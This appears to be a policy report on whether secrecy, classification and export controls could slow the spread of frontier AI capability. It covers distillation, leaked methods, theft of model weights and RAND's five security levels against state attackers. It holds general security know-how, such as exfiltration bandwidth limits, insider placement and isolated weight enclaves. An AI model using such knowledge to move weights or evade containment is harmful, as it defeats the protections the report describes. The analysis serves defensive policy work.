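# Which Routes of AI Diffusion Could Secrecy Close?

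## What spreads when AI capability spreads, and what secrecy can act on

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. A few companies build these models, with the leading ones in the United States and other developers behind them. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Lohn (2026) estimated that Chinese models have tended to trail the American leaders by about half a year. Rivals catch up partly through their own research and partly through what they take, buy or learn from the leader. A channel is any route by which a capability, or the means to build it, passes from the leading developer to others. Secrecy is an attempt to close channels. Its strictest form is classification, which by law limits information to vetted people who need to know it and punishes disclosure, though a company can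 impose rules nearly as strict on itself.

### From training run to public service

The three inputs to a frontier model are compute, data and algorithms, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Compute is the work done by large numbers of specialised chips, and analysts often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. In pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage, the chips run for weeks or months while the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text and software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. The weights are stored in a large file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

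Post-training then changes the weights again so that the model follows instructions and works through problems instead of just continuing a text. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. Finally, the developer loads the weights onto servers and sells access through a chat page or an interface that lets customers' programs send requests. Customers receive answers to their prompts, but the weights stay on the servers. Some developers instead publish the weights, making an open-weight model that anyone may download.

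Every stage depends on methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term algorithmic insight for a technique or design know-how that materially improves an AI system, whether it applies before and during training, after training, or when the finished model runs. An algorithmic secret is an insight that its owner keeps confidential. Better methods can substitute for extra chips. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Analysts measure a single method's value by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one.

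### Six channels and what each one carries

| Channel | Where it opens | What a rival obtains |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen model weights | Wherever the developer stores or runs the file | A finished capability |
| Copying through the public service | After release, through questions and answers | An imitation of the capability |
| Leaked algorithmic insights | At any stage, from code, documents or talk | Means to build the next model |
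| Researchers who change employers | At any stage, when someone leaves | The same means, with know-how that nobody wrote down |
| Published papers and open releases | When a developer or academic chooses to publish | Methods, and with open weights a finished model too |
| Demonstration | When the developer announces or shows a result | The knowledge that someone can build it |

The second channel is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Lohn's testimony also covers smuggled chips. Chips strongly affect what a rival can do with anything it learns, but they are goods, and controlling goods at the border is different from keeping information secret.

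Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model at once, without doing any research. An insight takes longer to become useful but may stay useful for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rival that obtained the technique before its inventors described it publicly would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. A rival needs chips, data and engineers to use an insight this way, though one without them might still sell the insight to a richer party.

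The channels overlap. Access to weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, and a departing researcher may remember information that a colleague could have leaked on paper. Outsiders can also infer some methods from a product's behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say competitors could notice and reverse-engineer the general concept of a reasoning model, one that works through a problem before answering, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

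### What classification consists of in the United States

The ordinary classification system rests on an executive order, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). An official with classification authority may classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had it produced or controls it. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The level depends on the expected damage: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

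To see classified material, a person needs a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and a need to know that particular material for the job. Compartments restrict access further, so a cleared engineer on one part of a programme cannot read about another. People who have signed nondisclosure agreements may have to submit their manuscripts for review before publication. Criminal penalties, chiefly under the Espionage Act, back up these rules. Jack Teixeira, whom the FBI arrested in 2023 after secret assessments of the war in Ukraine circulated in online chat rooms, pleaded guilty under that law. Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D* that such trials are awkward for the government because evidence in open court can expose more of the secret.

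A company can copy much of this with compartments and nondisclosure agreements, but it cannot make disclosure a crime. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also doubt that firms could reach the top two of RAND's five security levels without government help.

In most cases, whether private AI work can be classified depends on whether the government owns or controls it. The order doesn't cover a training method that a company invents with its own money for its own products, but it could cover the same method if the company developed it under a government contract. The order also exempts basic scientific research not clearly related to national security, and it forbids officials to classify anything to restrain competition. Classification already applies to some of the government's own testing of frontier AI. Section 3 of the White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence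 Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, some nuclear information is secret from the moment someone creates it, hence the phrase "born secret". This "restricted data" covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on the production of special nuclear material or its use to generate energy, unless the government has declassified them. The rule holds for university physicists and private firms as much as for weapons laboratories, but the government has seldom applied it to private work. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows official secrecy, at first reported only one known case, then corrected itself when a serving and a former head of the Energy Department's classification office recalled two others, both involving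 laser technology. Because the definition covers only nuclear matters, a model's answer about warhead design might fall within it, but the method used to train the model would not.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 comes closer to private AI research, since it lets the government block disclosure of a patent application even when, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, the government neither owns nor controls the invention. An order lasts a year, and officials can renew it. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) counted 5,784 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2017, and 39 of that year's 132 new orders fell on private inventors whose work the government had no property interest in. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives a lower figure, about 50 of the 600,000 applications that arrive each year. On either count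 the orders are rare, and they depend on someone filing for a patent, so they don't cover a training recipe that a developer keeps as a trade secret.

### Export controls, and the order against Anthropic

Export law currently reaches furthest into private AI work. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover technical information as well as goods. Under their "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rules exempt material that is already widely available, so they affect what a company shares with foreign staff or partners much more than what it has already published.

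Model weights fit these rules best. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the technology item itself. The Biden administration created a control category for weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, so no standing entry on the control list names them. The Commerce Department can still send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company immediately and without public notice.

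It did so on 12 June 2026. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from two of that company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Two weeks later Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. A letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos but Major Questions Remain* exempted those partners' foreign staff and Anthropic's own. The department lifted the remaining restrictions less than three weeks after the original order, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

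It is less clear whether the order was lawful. Such letters were not new, but Just Security described the breadth of this one as unprecedented. The legal dispute is over the word "release". A customer who types a prompt never sees the weights or the source code, and Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. The government could reply that distillation turns access into a transfer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that reply weak, because the same regulations exclude compiled software from the deemed-export rule even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein thinks the overall framework is plausible on its face, but he too doubts that remote use is an export under existing rules. He notes that the House of Representatives saw a need to pass a bill in January 2026 to bring remote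 access within the law.

The current rules are also partly hidden. The June executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing of models, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes a licensing system in practice, under a framework that the administration has not published. Outsiders do not know which models the framework covers.

### What would need a new law

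No agency has a general power to classify AI research that a private company or university does for itself. Mark and Scher reach this conclusion even though they think such classification is sound policy, which makes it more persuasive. Courts now expect Congress to grant powers this important clearly, and Mark and Scher find no such grant. They also reject the Defense Production Act as a substitute, because Congress wrote it to increase the supply of critical goods, not to stop people from publishing.

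A new statute would then have to satisfy the First Amendment. An order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher draw from that case a test of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a district judge blocked a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on born secrecy. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, more readily than weights, which only instruct a machine, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on either.

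Procedure would also take time. By their figures, a significant new rule may spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open to public comment, and up to 90 more days in final review, for a total of up to seven or eight months, not counting drafting. Congress could waive these steps, and rules on military matters may be exempt from some of them.

### When a channel counts as closed

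Secrecy is rarely permanent, and a rival may find the same AI method without help. Closing a channel therefore means holding something back for longer than rivals would need to find or build it without that channel. Suppose a competitor would work out a training method in ten months. A leak in the second month would save it eight months of work. By the twelfth month, a leak would save it none, so the channel would have been effectively closed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat the time rivals would need as part of an insight's shelf life, which they say can run from weeks to years, whereas the 2009 classification order sets a default term of ten years. Lohn's half-year gap is only a rough guide to how long rivals would need, because Chinese developers have had open channels all along and might need longer without them.

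Whether secrecy can last that long depends first on whether there is a bounded object or group to guard. A weights file has a location, and its owner can list the people and machines with access to it. A training recipe, by contrast, may exist in code, in an internal memo and in the memories of the people who wrote it, all at the same time.

The second question is whether the leader's laws apply to the source. The US government can bind American companies and people on American soil, and its export rules cover some American technology abroad. But a researcher in Beijing or Paris who discovers a method independently has no duty under American law to keep it secret.

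The leader must also be able to keep using the capability while the channel is shut. An intelligence agency can read intercepted messages for years without revealing how it broke the code. But AI companies make money by letting outsiders query their models. In the two weeks after the June order, Anthropic still held the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but had no customers using either.

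## Three views of how much secrecy could hold back

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that AI secrets leak. They disagree about how much of the American lead depends on those secrets, and about whether a government could keep them. Some writers think strict secrecy could preserve most of a lead. Others think the supply of chips decides who leads, so guarding chips does more good than guarding ideas. A third group expects capability to spread whatever a state does, and sees secrecy mainly as a burden on the country that imposes it. Some people combine parts of these views, most prominently Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

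### Secrecy could hold most of a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series he published in June 2024, soon after OpenAI fired him. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work, might be three or four years away, and he wanted developers to protect both their model weights and their algorithmic secrets. He considered protecting the secrets more urgent. A stolen copy of GPT-4, OpenAI's main model at the time, would have done China little good without the methods used to build it. The weights most worth stealing did not exist yet, but researchers were already working out the methods that would produce them.

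Aschenbrenner argued that most people underrated those methods because AI companies had published nearly everything until about 2022. The basic recipe was to train a transformer, the network design behind modern language models, on a great deal of internet text. That recipe and many refinements to it were public, so any company that could raise enough money could build a fairly good model. By 2024, almost all frontier progress came from inside a few companies, academia contributed surprisingly little, and the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances. If they could also stop the leaks, he expected a few American developers to pull far ahead of everyone else.

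He also expected developers to run short of text to train on, a limit he called the data wall. American companies were working on ways around it, such as reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text, and a rival without those methods might stay stuck however many chips it had. Including ordinary yearly gains in efficiency, he thought the secrets could be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute. By comparison, he estimated that American export controls on chips raised China's computing costs perhaps threefold.

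He thought companies could protect secrets of this kind, though hardly any were doing so. Thousands of people at the leading companies had access to the most important ones, with, by his account, almost no background checks or internal barriers. But he guessed that, while more people needed the general idea of a given breakthrough, only dozens at any one company needed its key implementation details. A company could vet those people, separate their work from everyone else's and watch them closely. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which kept their edge even though people in the business had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor would be enough to destroy it.

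Trading firms do not usually face the full effort of a foreign intelligence service. Aschenbrenner thought AI companies would need the government's help to withstand one, since it can vet staff intensively and threaten leakers with prison. His proposed measures included data centres cut off from outside networks, research offices built to the standard for classified work, and a rule that no one could run code without other people's approval. He wanted the same protection for the machines that serve finished models to users. A security specialist had told him that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal AGI weights if it made the theft its first priority, and that reducing the risk to single-digit percentages would take more or less a government project.

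All this would slow research. He argued that a company accepting a 10 per cent slowdown alone would lose ground to its American competitors, so no company wanted to go first. If every company accepted it, the country would keep an advantage that grew at 90 per cent of the old speed, whereas with open leaks it would keep none. He also thought waiting would make the slowdown worse, because he expected the government to impose extreme security eventually, and unprepared companies would then have to do everything at once.

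He also did not think the United States could stay ahead just by advancing faster than its secrets leaked. China might be able to build larger data centres, and could then win with models that were only as good as American ones. A lead of one or two months would also leave no time to deal with safety problems, while one or two years would leave a reasonable margin.

Aschenbrenner's historical precedent is a single unpublished result. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld measurements showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. Early the next year, Walther Bothe in Germany measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it could not. Bothe had no published figure to check against, and the German project turned to heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner says doomed it.

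He also predicted that if security stayed as it was in mid-2024, the United States would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest, and that the damage would be irreversible. He still had some hope because he believed China did not yet take AGI seriously enough to use its most extreme methods, so American security only had to improve faster than Chinese espionage did.

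Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, thought much of the damage had already happened. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including researchers at the leading labs, former government hackers and former special forces soldiers. They concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier labs. In earlier work, insiders had told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Outsiders cannot check much of this testimony because the sources are unnamed.

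If Harris and Harris are right, the United States has no lead to lose until someone secures the labs, and faster American research mainly means faster Chinese research, so the usual worry that security would slow the country down is misplaced. Because Chinese agencies spy on American companies and American agencies do not, they think Beijing may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than Washington does. They describe how to run a national project in new data centres with security designed in from the start, since secure buildings and redesigned chips take years and can't be added in a crisis. But they also call Chinese labs genuine contenders even without espionage, so they are claiming that security could keep a lead, not that it would remove the competitor.

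Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, also supports classification, though he has written at length about the harm that excessive government secrecy does. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold 2025) proposes that the state treat the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. For models of intermediate risk, the state would enforce secrecy only for especially sensitive things such as weights and new algorithms. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Arnold sorts models by traits such as their capacity for autonomous decisions and strategic planning. For private research, Congress would have to create most of this system.

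Amodei supported this side in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said that many algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them, thought they might be succeeding, and asked for more government help. Such secrets are worth guarding because they are so valuable, but they are hard to guard because a person can memorize a few lines of code. At the same event, however, he called export controls on chips the most important policy for American national security.

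### Compute decides, so guard the chips

Amodei's argument at that event began with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap, capable models had alarmed Washington two months earlier. He disagreed with the many people who took those models as proof that chips no longer mattered much. He said the cost of reaching any given level of AI performance was already falling about fourfold a year as methods improved, and DeepSeek's model fit that trend. Developers with more chips keep their advantage when methods improve. If an advance cuts the cost of a model from $1 billion to $10 million, a developer with $1 billion to spend can build a much better model and stay ahead.

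In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, examines the same argument in more detail and asks whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could stay competitive. A gap that large is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A poorer lab could try to invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or distil the leaders' models. Epoch AI asks whether each approach would help the poorer lab more than the richer one. If the leader has 10 units of compute and the rival has 1, a method that doubles efficiency for both gives them 20 and 2 units of effective compute, so the leader still has ten times as much.

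The richer side probably has the advantage in invention. Researchers need compute to find out whether an idea works at scale, and experiments take up most of the compute that AI labs buy. Some methods, including the transformer, also bring larger gains to labs that train with more compute. The leaders can also outbid others for talent. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But Epoch AI grants that a poorer lab has more reason to gamble on a method that saves a lot of compute. A leader may prefer a proven method because a failed training run costs it much more.

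Copying is the part of this argument most relevant to secrecy. Outsiders have reproduced several breakthroughs within months of their release. But even a lab that understood a new model perfectly on the day it came out would need perhaps three months for a training run, and by then the leader would have made further progress. The richest companies also learn from poorer labs by reading their papers and hiring their staff. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying does not let them skip research. Epoch AI thinks distillation helps followers more than the other two routes do, and guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

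In this view, a leaked method narrows the leader's advantage but doesn't eliminate it. Epoch AI says its evidence is limited and that it cannot rule out a surprise, especially if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. Its argument also applies only to the side with more chips, whereas Aschenbrenner worried that China might build more computing power than the United States. Epoch AI expects export controls and the difficulty of making chips to keep China behind for two or three years, but is much less certain about the period after that.

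In *2028* (2026), Anthropic turns the compute argument into a policy programme. The paper calls algorithmic improvements "a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". They are also a product of compute, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and discover more improvements, and this feedback strengthens as AI systems do more of the research. The paper cites an analysis in which Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, produces only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

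The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States and its allies have closed the gaps in their chip controls and disrupted distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, they have done neither, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Anthropic attributes today's narrow gap to smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad, and networks of fraudulent accounts that collect the outputs of American models on a large scale. It wants Congress to make clear that such "distillation attacks" are illegal, and American labs to share intelligence about them with one another and with the government. So even a company that regards compute as the decisive input also wants controls on information. Anthropic adds that chip controls and measures against distillation support each other, because a lab needs a fair amount of compute to distil a model effectively.

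Amodei restated these priorities in a late July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website. He called keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from China the most efficient and direct way to stop an authoritarian state from overtaking the United States. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of the frontier but not level with it.

A stolen model also differs from a shipment of chips in how long it stays useful. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that whoever has enough chips can keep making new models. He said that using a stolen model to develop the next one is substantially harder than running it, because its makers optimised it for their own computers. He still wanted strong protection for weights. He thought keeping the most powerful models from state thieves for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible, with help from American counterintelligence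 and from AI models that are good at cyber defence. Two years was also the largest lead he considered feasible, and he suggested using perhaps six months of it to make American systems safe.

Anthropic has a commercial stake here because cheap Chinese models compete with the models it sells access to. Amodei denies that he is trying to protect the business, and he opposes a ban on open-weight models. He argues that banning American companies from using them would not affect a model that China trained in secret and gave only to its army.

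### Capability will spread whatever a state does

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nonproliferation, their term for keeping powerful AI in few hands. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they apply the term to chip export controls, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open weights. They are therefore criticizing more than secrecy, and some of their objections also apply to guarding chips.

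They argue that such policies are nearly impossible to enforce. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and many organisations share their complete code, data and training methods. States and rich companies can afford even the most expensive training runs, so controls would need unprecedented international cooperation. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware also keep lowering the cost of training. A government might start by watching the few data centres large enough to train a worrying model, but as costs fall it would have to watch more and more data centres, and its controls would become harsher and less effective.

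In a newer essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast controlling AI with controlling nuclear weapons. Nuclear control took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and at times military force. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs material that is hard to get. They see no such physical bottleneck in AI, and say that adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities within months. To keep those capabilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and then even paid access to capable closed ones. They ask supporters of strong controls to say in advance where the restrictions would stop, and whether they would include, for instance, limits on researchers moving between countries.

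Their own precedent is encryption software. The American government put export controls on it, proposed guaranteed access for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes a similar point about bottlenecks. Chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, but smugglers have moved them in large numbers and China may in time learn to make equivalents. The commentary also questions how much a lead is worth. Even an old and simple nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. If freely available models that trail the frontier are good enough for most business,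 criminal and military purposes, then holding back the best model withholds much less than the size of the lead suggests. Both the commentary and a 2026 article in Just Security accept that export controls buy time, but the article concludes that controls can no longer determine who leads in AI.

Claude Mythos gave this side a new example. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to the model, which was exceptionally good at finding software flaws, to a small group of organisations so that they could fix their systems first. *Model Panic*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, reports that within weeks two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same code by running older open-weight models together. Anthropic had kept control of the model, but the ability to find those flaws was already available elsewhere. *Model Panic* concludes that controlling one supplier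 only determines who gets a capability easily and who has to work for it. It does not conclude that Mythos was overrated.

R Street also argues that the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic's models helped Chinese competitors. One day after the order, Zhipu released GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that R Street rates as close to the leading American models at roughly a fifth of the price. R Street argues that developers in Jakarta or Nairobi will not build on technology that Washington can switch off, and will use what is available.

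Secrecy can also weaken security. When most applications depend on a handful of models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in every application that uses that model, much as computer worms spread through machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a country that relies on keeping models scarce will neglect its other defences and be badly exposed when a model's weights leak. And if only a few companies have the expertise to build advanced models, only their researchers can study the safety of those models in depth.

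Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes the industry version of this argument. More than 200 companies and other organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed the letter, which is dated 24 July 2026. They concede that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models, and that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see. They want policymakers to treat distillation as a normal technique and act only against its unlawful uses. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software, and would gain from cheap and plentiful models.

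Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but he doubted that broad access necessarily favours defenders. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute.

Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on resilience, meaning preparing society to withstand harm when capabilities spread. Their proposals include AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic biological material. They don't oppose every control. In the newer essay they call chip export controls a modest intervention and accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also acknowledge that wide availability could make a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people,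 harder to control, though they regard that danger as speculative. That view explains much of their disagreement with Aschenbrenner. A lead of several months could be decisive if AI is about to automate its own development, but it matters far less if society takes years to absorb each advance.

### The cruxes

A central disagreement is whether a developer can protect model weights from a determined state. Aschenbrenner and the Harrises think it can, given government help and years of preparation, and Amodei thinks two years of protection might be possible. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather plan for theft. If developers can't protect the weights, secrecy about methods loses much of its value once a model can do AI research, because a thief could use the stolen model to rediscover the methods.

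The views also differ on whether a company can let people use a model and still prevent others from copying its capability. If Anthropic is right about distillation, China is close to the frontier partly because its developers train on the answers that customers see. An important question is whether companies can stop this copying by screening accounts, or only by withdrawing their best models from sale.

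On ideas and the people who carry them, Aschenbrenner's account of a few dozen insiders and Narayanan and Kapoor's account of widespread knowledge could both be accurate. General methods may be widely known while only a small group knows the details that make them work at scale. If so, the disagreement is about how much of a breakthrough's value lies in those details, and whether the group can stay small as its members talk, publish and change jobs.

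Keeping the details secret may not help for long if knowing that something works is enough for others to repeat it. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that many athletes matched once one of them had broken it. A rival that has seen a result knows the goal is possible and can put its whole effort into reaching it. Secrecy would then delay the rival only by the time it takes to work out the details, unless the developer also hid the result.

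The last key question is how much compute a secret is worth, and those who emphasize secrecy and those who emphasize chips may disagree about it less than they seem to. Suppose the leader has ten times as many chips as its rival and a secret method that makes each chip ten times as productive, giving it a hundredfold advantage in effective compute. If the method leaks, the advantage falls to tenfold. The leader is still ahead, as Epoch AI would expect, but has lost nine-tenths of its advantage, as Aschenbrenner fears. If the two have the same number of chips, the same leak erases the lead.

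## Stolen model weights

Model weights are easier to keep secret than anything else an AI developer owns. The developer stores them in one large file on machines it chooses, and few employees need access to the file because most work requires only the model's answers. A thief has to take nearly all of the file, because the model needs numbers from every part of it to produce an answer.

The five security levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) of how a developer could protect this file. They chose to focus on weights partly because other secrets are harder to contain. A model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and many researchers and engineers need to know it. Much of the training data comes from public sources, so the developer never had sole control of it. By contrast, people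 who work with weights can usually do so through software that returns results without letting them copy the file.

### How size helps the defender

An intruder who has reached the machine holding a one-terabyte model could copy the whole file out in about 12 days at one megabyte a second. If the connection is limited to ten kilobytes a second, the copy takes just over three years, and by then the developer and its rivals would probably all have much better models. A limit that low effectively closes this route even after a break-in. It does almost nothing to protect ideas, because a two-kilobyte note describing a training method would pass through the same connection in a fifth of a second.

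The limit must be built into the hardware, because an intruder who controls the computer could switch off a software limit. It also needs a margin, because a thief can shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, with some loss of quality.

Serving customers is a bigger problem. Ten kilobytes a second is roughly 1,700 words of plain English, which is plenty for a research team reading a model's results. But ten thousand customers who each receive ten words a second need about 600 kilobytes a second in total, and a connection that fast could carry the terabyte out in under three weeks. The specialists Nevo and colleagues consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with ordinary work, while others thought they would badly hamper legitimate users without stopping thieves.

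### RAND's attackers and security levels

Nevo and colleagues defined each security level by the kind of attacker it should stop. They described the attackers by the staff, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Attacker | Comparable staff and time | Budget | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, for days | Up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access records |
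| 2 | Professionals making an opportunistic attempt | One capable person, for weeks | Up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for months | Up to $1 million | Software that resists copying, an insider-threat programme |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, for a year | Up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers of security |
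| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

An insider at level 3 may have little money or hacking skill but already has access to sensitive systems. The strongest states can run level 4 operations more than 100 times a year, and they reserve level 5 operations for a handful of targets. The definition of level 5 security is also weaker than the others. A level 4 system can "likely" stop most level 4 attacks, but someone could only plausibly claim that a level 5 system can stop most level 5 attacks.

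To build the scale, Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies. They listed 38 methods of attack, ranging from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked the experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. The estimates for some methods differed widely between classes. For example, the experts gave a criminal group at most a 20% chance of getting its own candidate hired, and a top-priority state operation more than an 80% chance. A developer with excellent network security could therefore still lose its weights by hiring an attacker's candidate.

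These are expert judgements. The experts largely agreed on what levels 1 and 2 require, but they disagreed about defending against the strongest states. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough, and others thought no system could seriously hinder those states. The experts also disagreed over how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted the number cut to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

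The attacker classes may also be out of date, because RAND described them in 2024 by the number of people involved. In 2026, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. If models can do much of a hacker's work, a team of ten may be able to attempt what once took a hundred. Defenders can use the same models to find their own flaws, so the net effect on RAND's scale is unclear.

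### What level 5 would demand

At level 5, a developer would keep its weights on a network with no outside connection, except for copies in use by customers. Even people allowed into the room could not take large amounts of data out. Someone would supervise every visit, and guards would routinely inspect devices. The developer would make its own software and hardware or buy them only from extremely reliable suppliers. Overall, the protection would match what the US government requires for its most closely held secrets. If an important system broke down, staff would leave it broken rather than connect an outside device to repair it.

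Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024) called level 5 "currently not possible". Nobody then had equipment that could lock a commercial model's weights inside a device, let customers query the model, and withstand attacks by the strongest states. They thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop and install. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that the next step was confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area of the processor, so an intruder who controls the rest of the machine still can't read the weights.

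RAND also expected companies to need help from the national security agencies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give some reasons in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. A private employer can interview applicants and check their references, but it may not be able to vet them well enough to find a foreign agent. The government also reserves some of its best encryption equipment, and a programme that certifies trusted chip factories, for itself and its contractors. A company could get some of this help through a classified contract or an information-sharing agreement, but other parts might need new legislation.

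### Where companies stand in 2026

Leading developers appear to be near level 3, so they can probably resist criminals but not a determined state. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. A few might have had some level 4 measures, and some were well behind. Researchers at some companies still kept weights on their own machines, including laptops, though she expected that practice to decline. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the frontier companies at roughly level 3.

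The two estimates suggest modest progress in a year. Thiergart stressed that hers was a personal judgement, since the companies did not publish their levels. An average would also hide important differences, because a thief needs only one poorly protected copy. RAND's levels follow the same logic, in that stronger software defences do not make up for a weak lock or an unvetted contractor.

Thiergart leads the Security Level 5 Task Force with Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. The Task Force began work in March 2025, and a year later its technical group had about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier labs. It wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding they need it. Companies would not have to pay the full cost now, but they would still have to order the buildings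 and chips years ahead.

The draft standard of March 2026 describes two zones. Research and training take place on a network with no outside connections. A much smaller area within it, called a weight enclave, holds the most sensitive models and runs only code that the company has tested and approved. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, as in the terabyte example. To stay under the limit, a model inside could send out only a plan for an experiment, and weaker models outside could run it. Software could also delete a model's long working notes and release only its answer.

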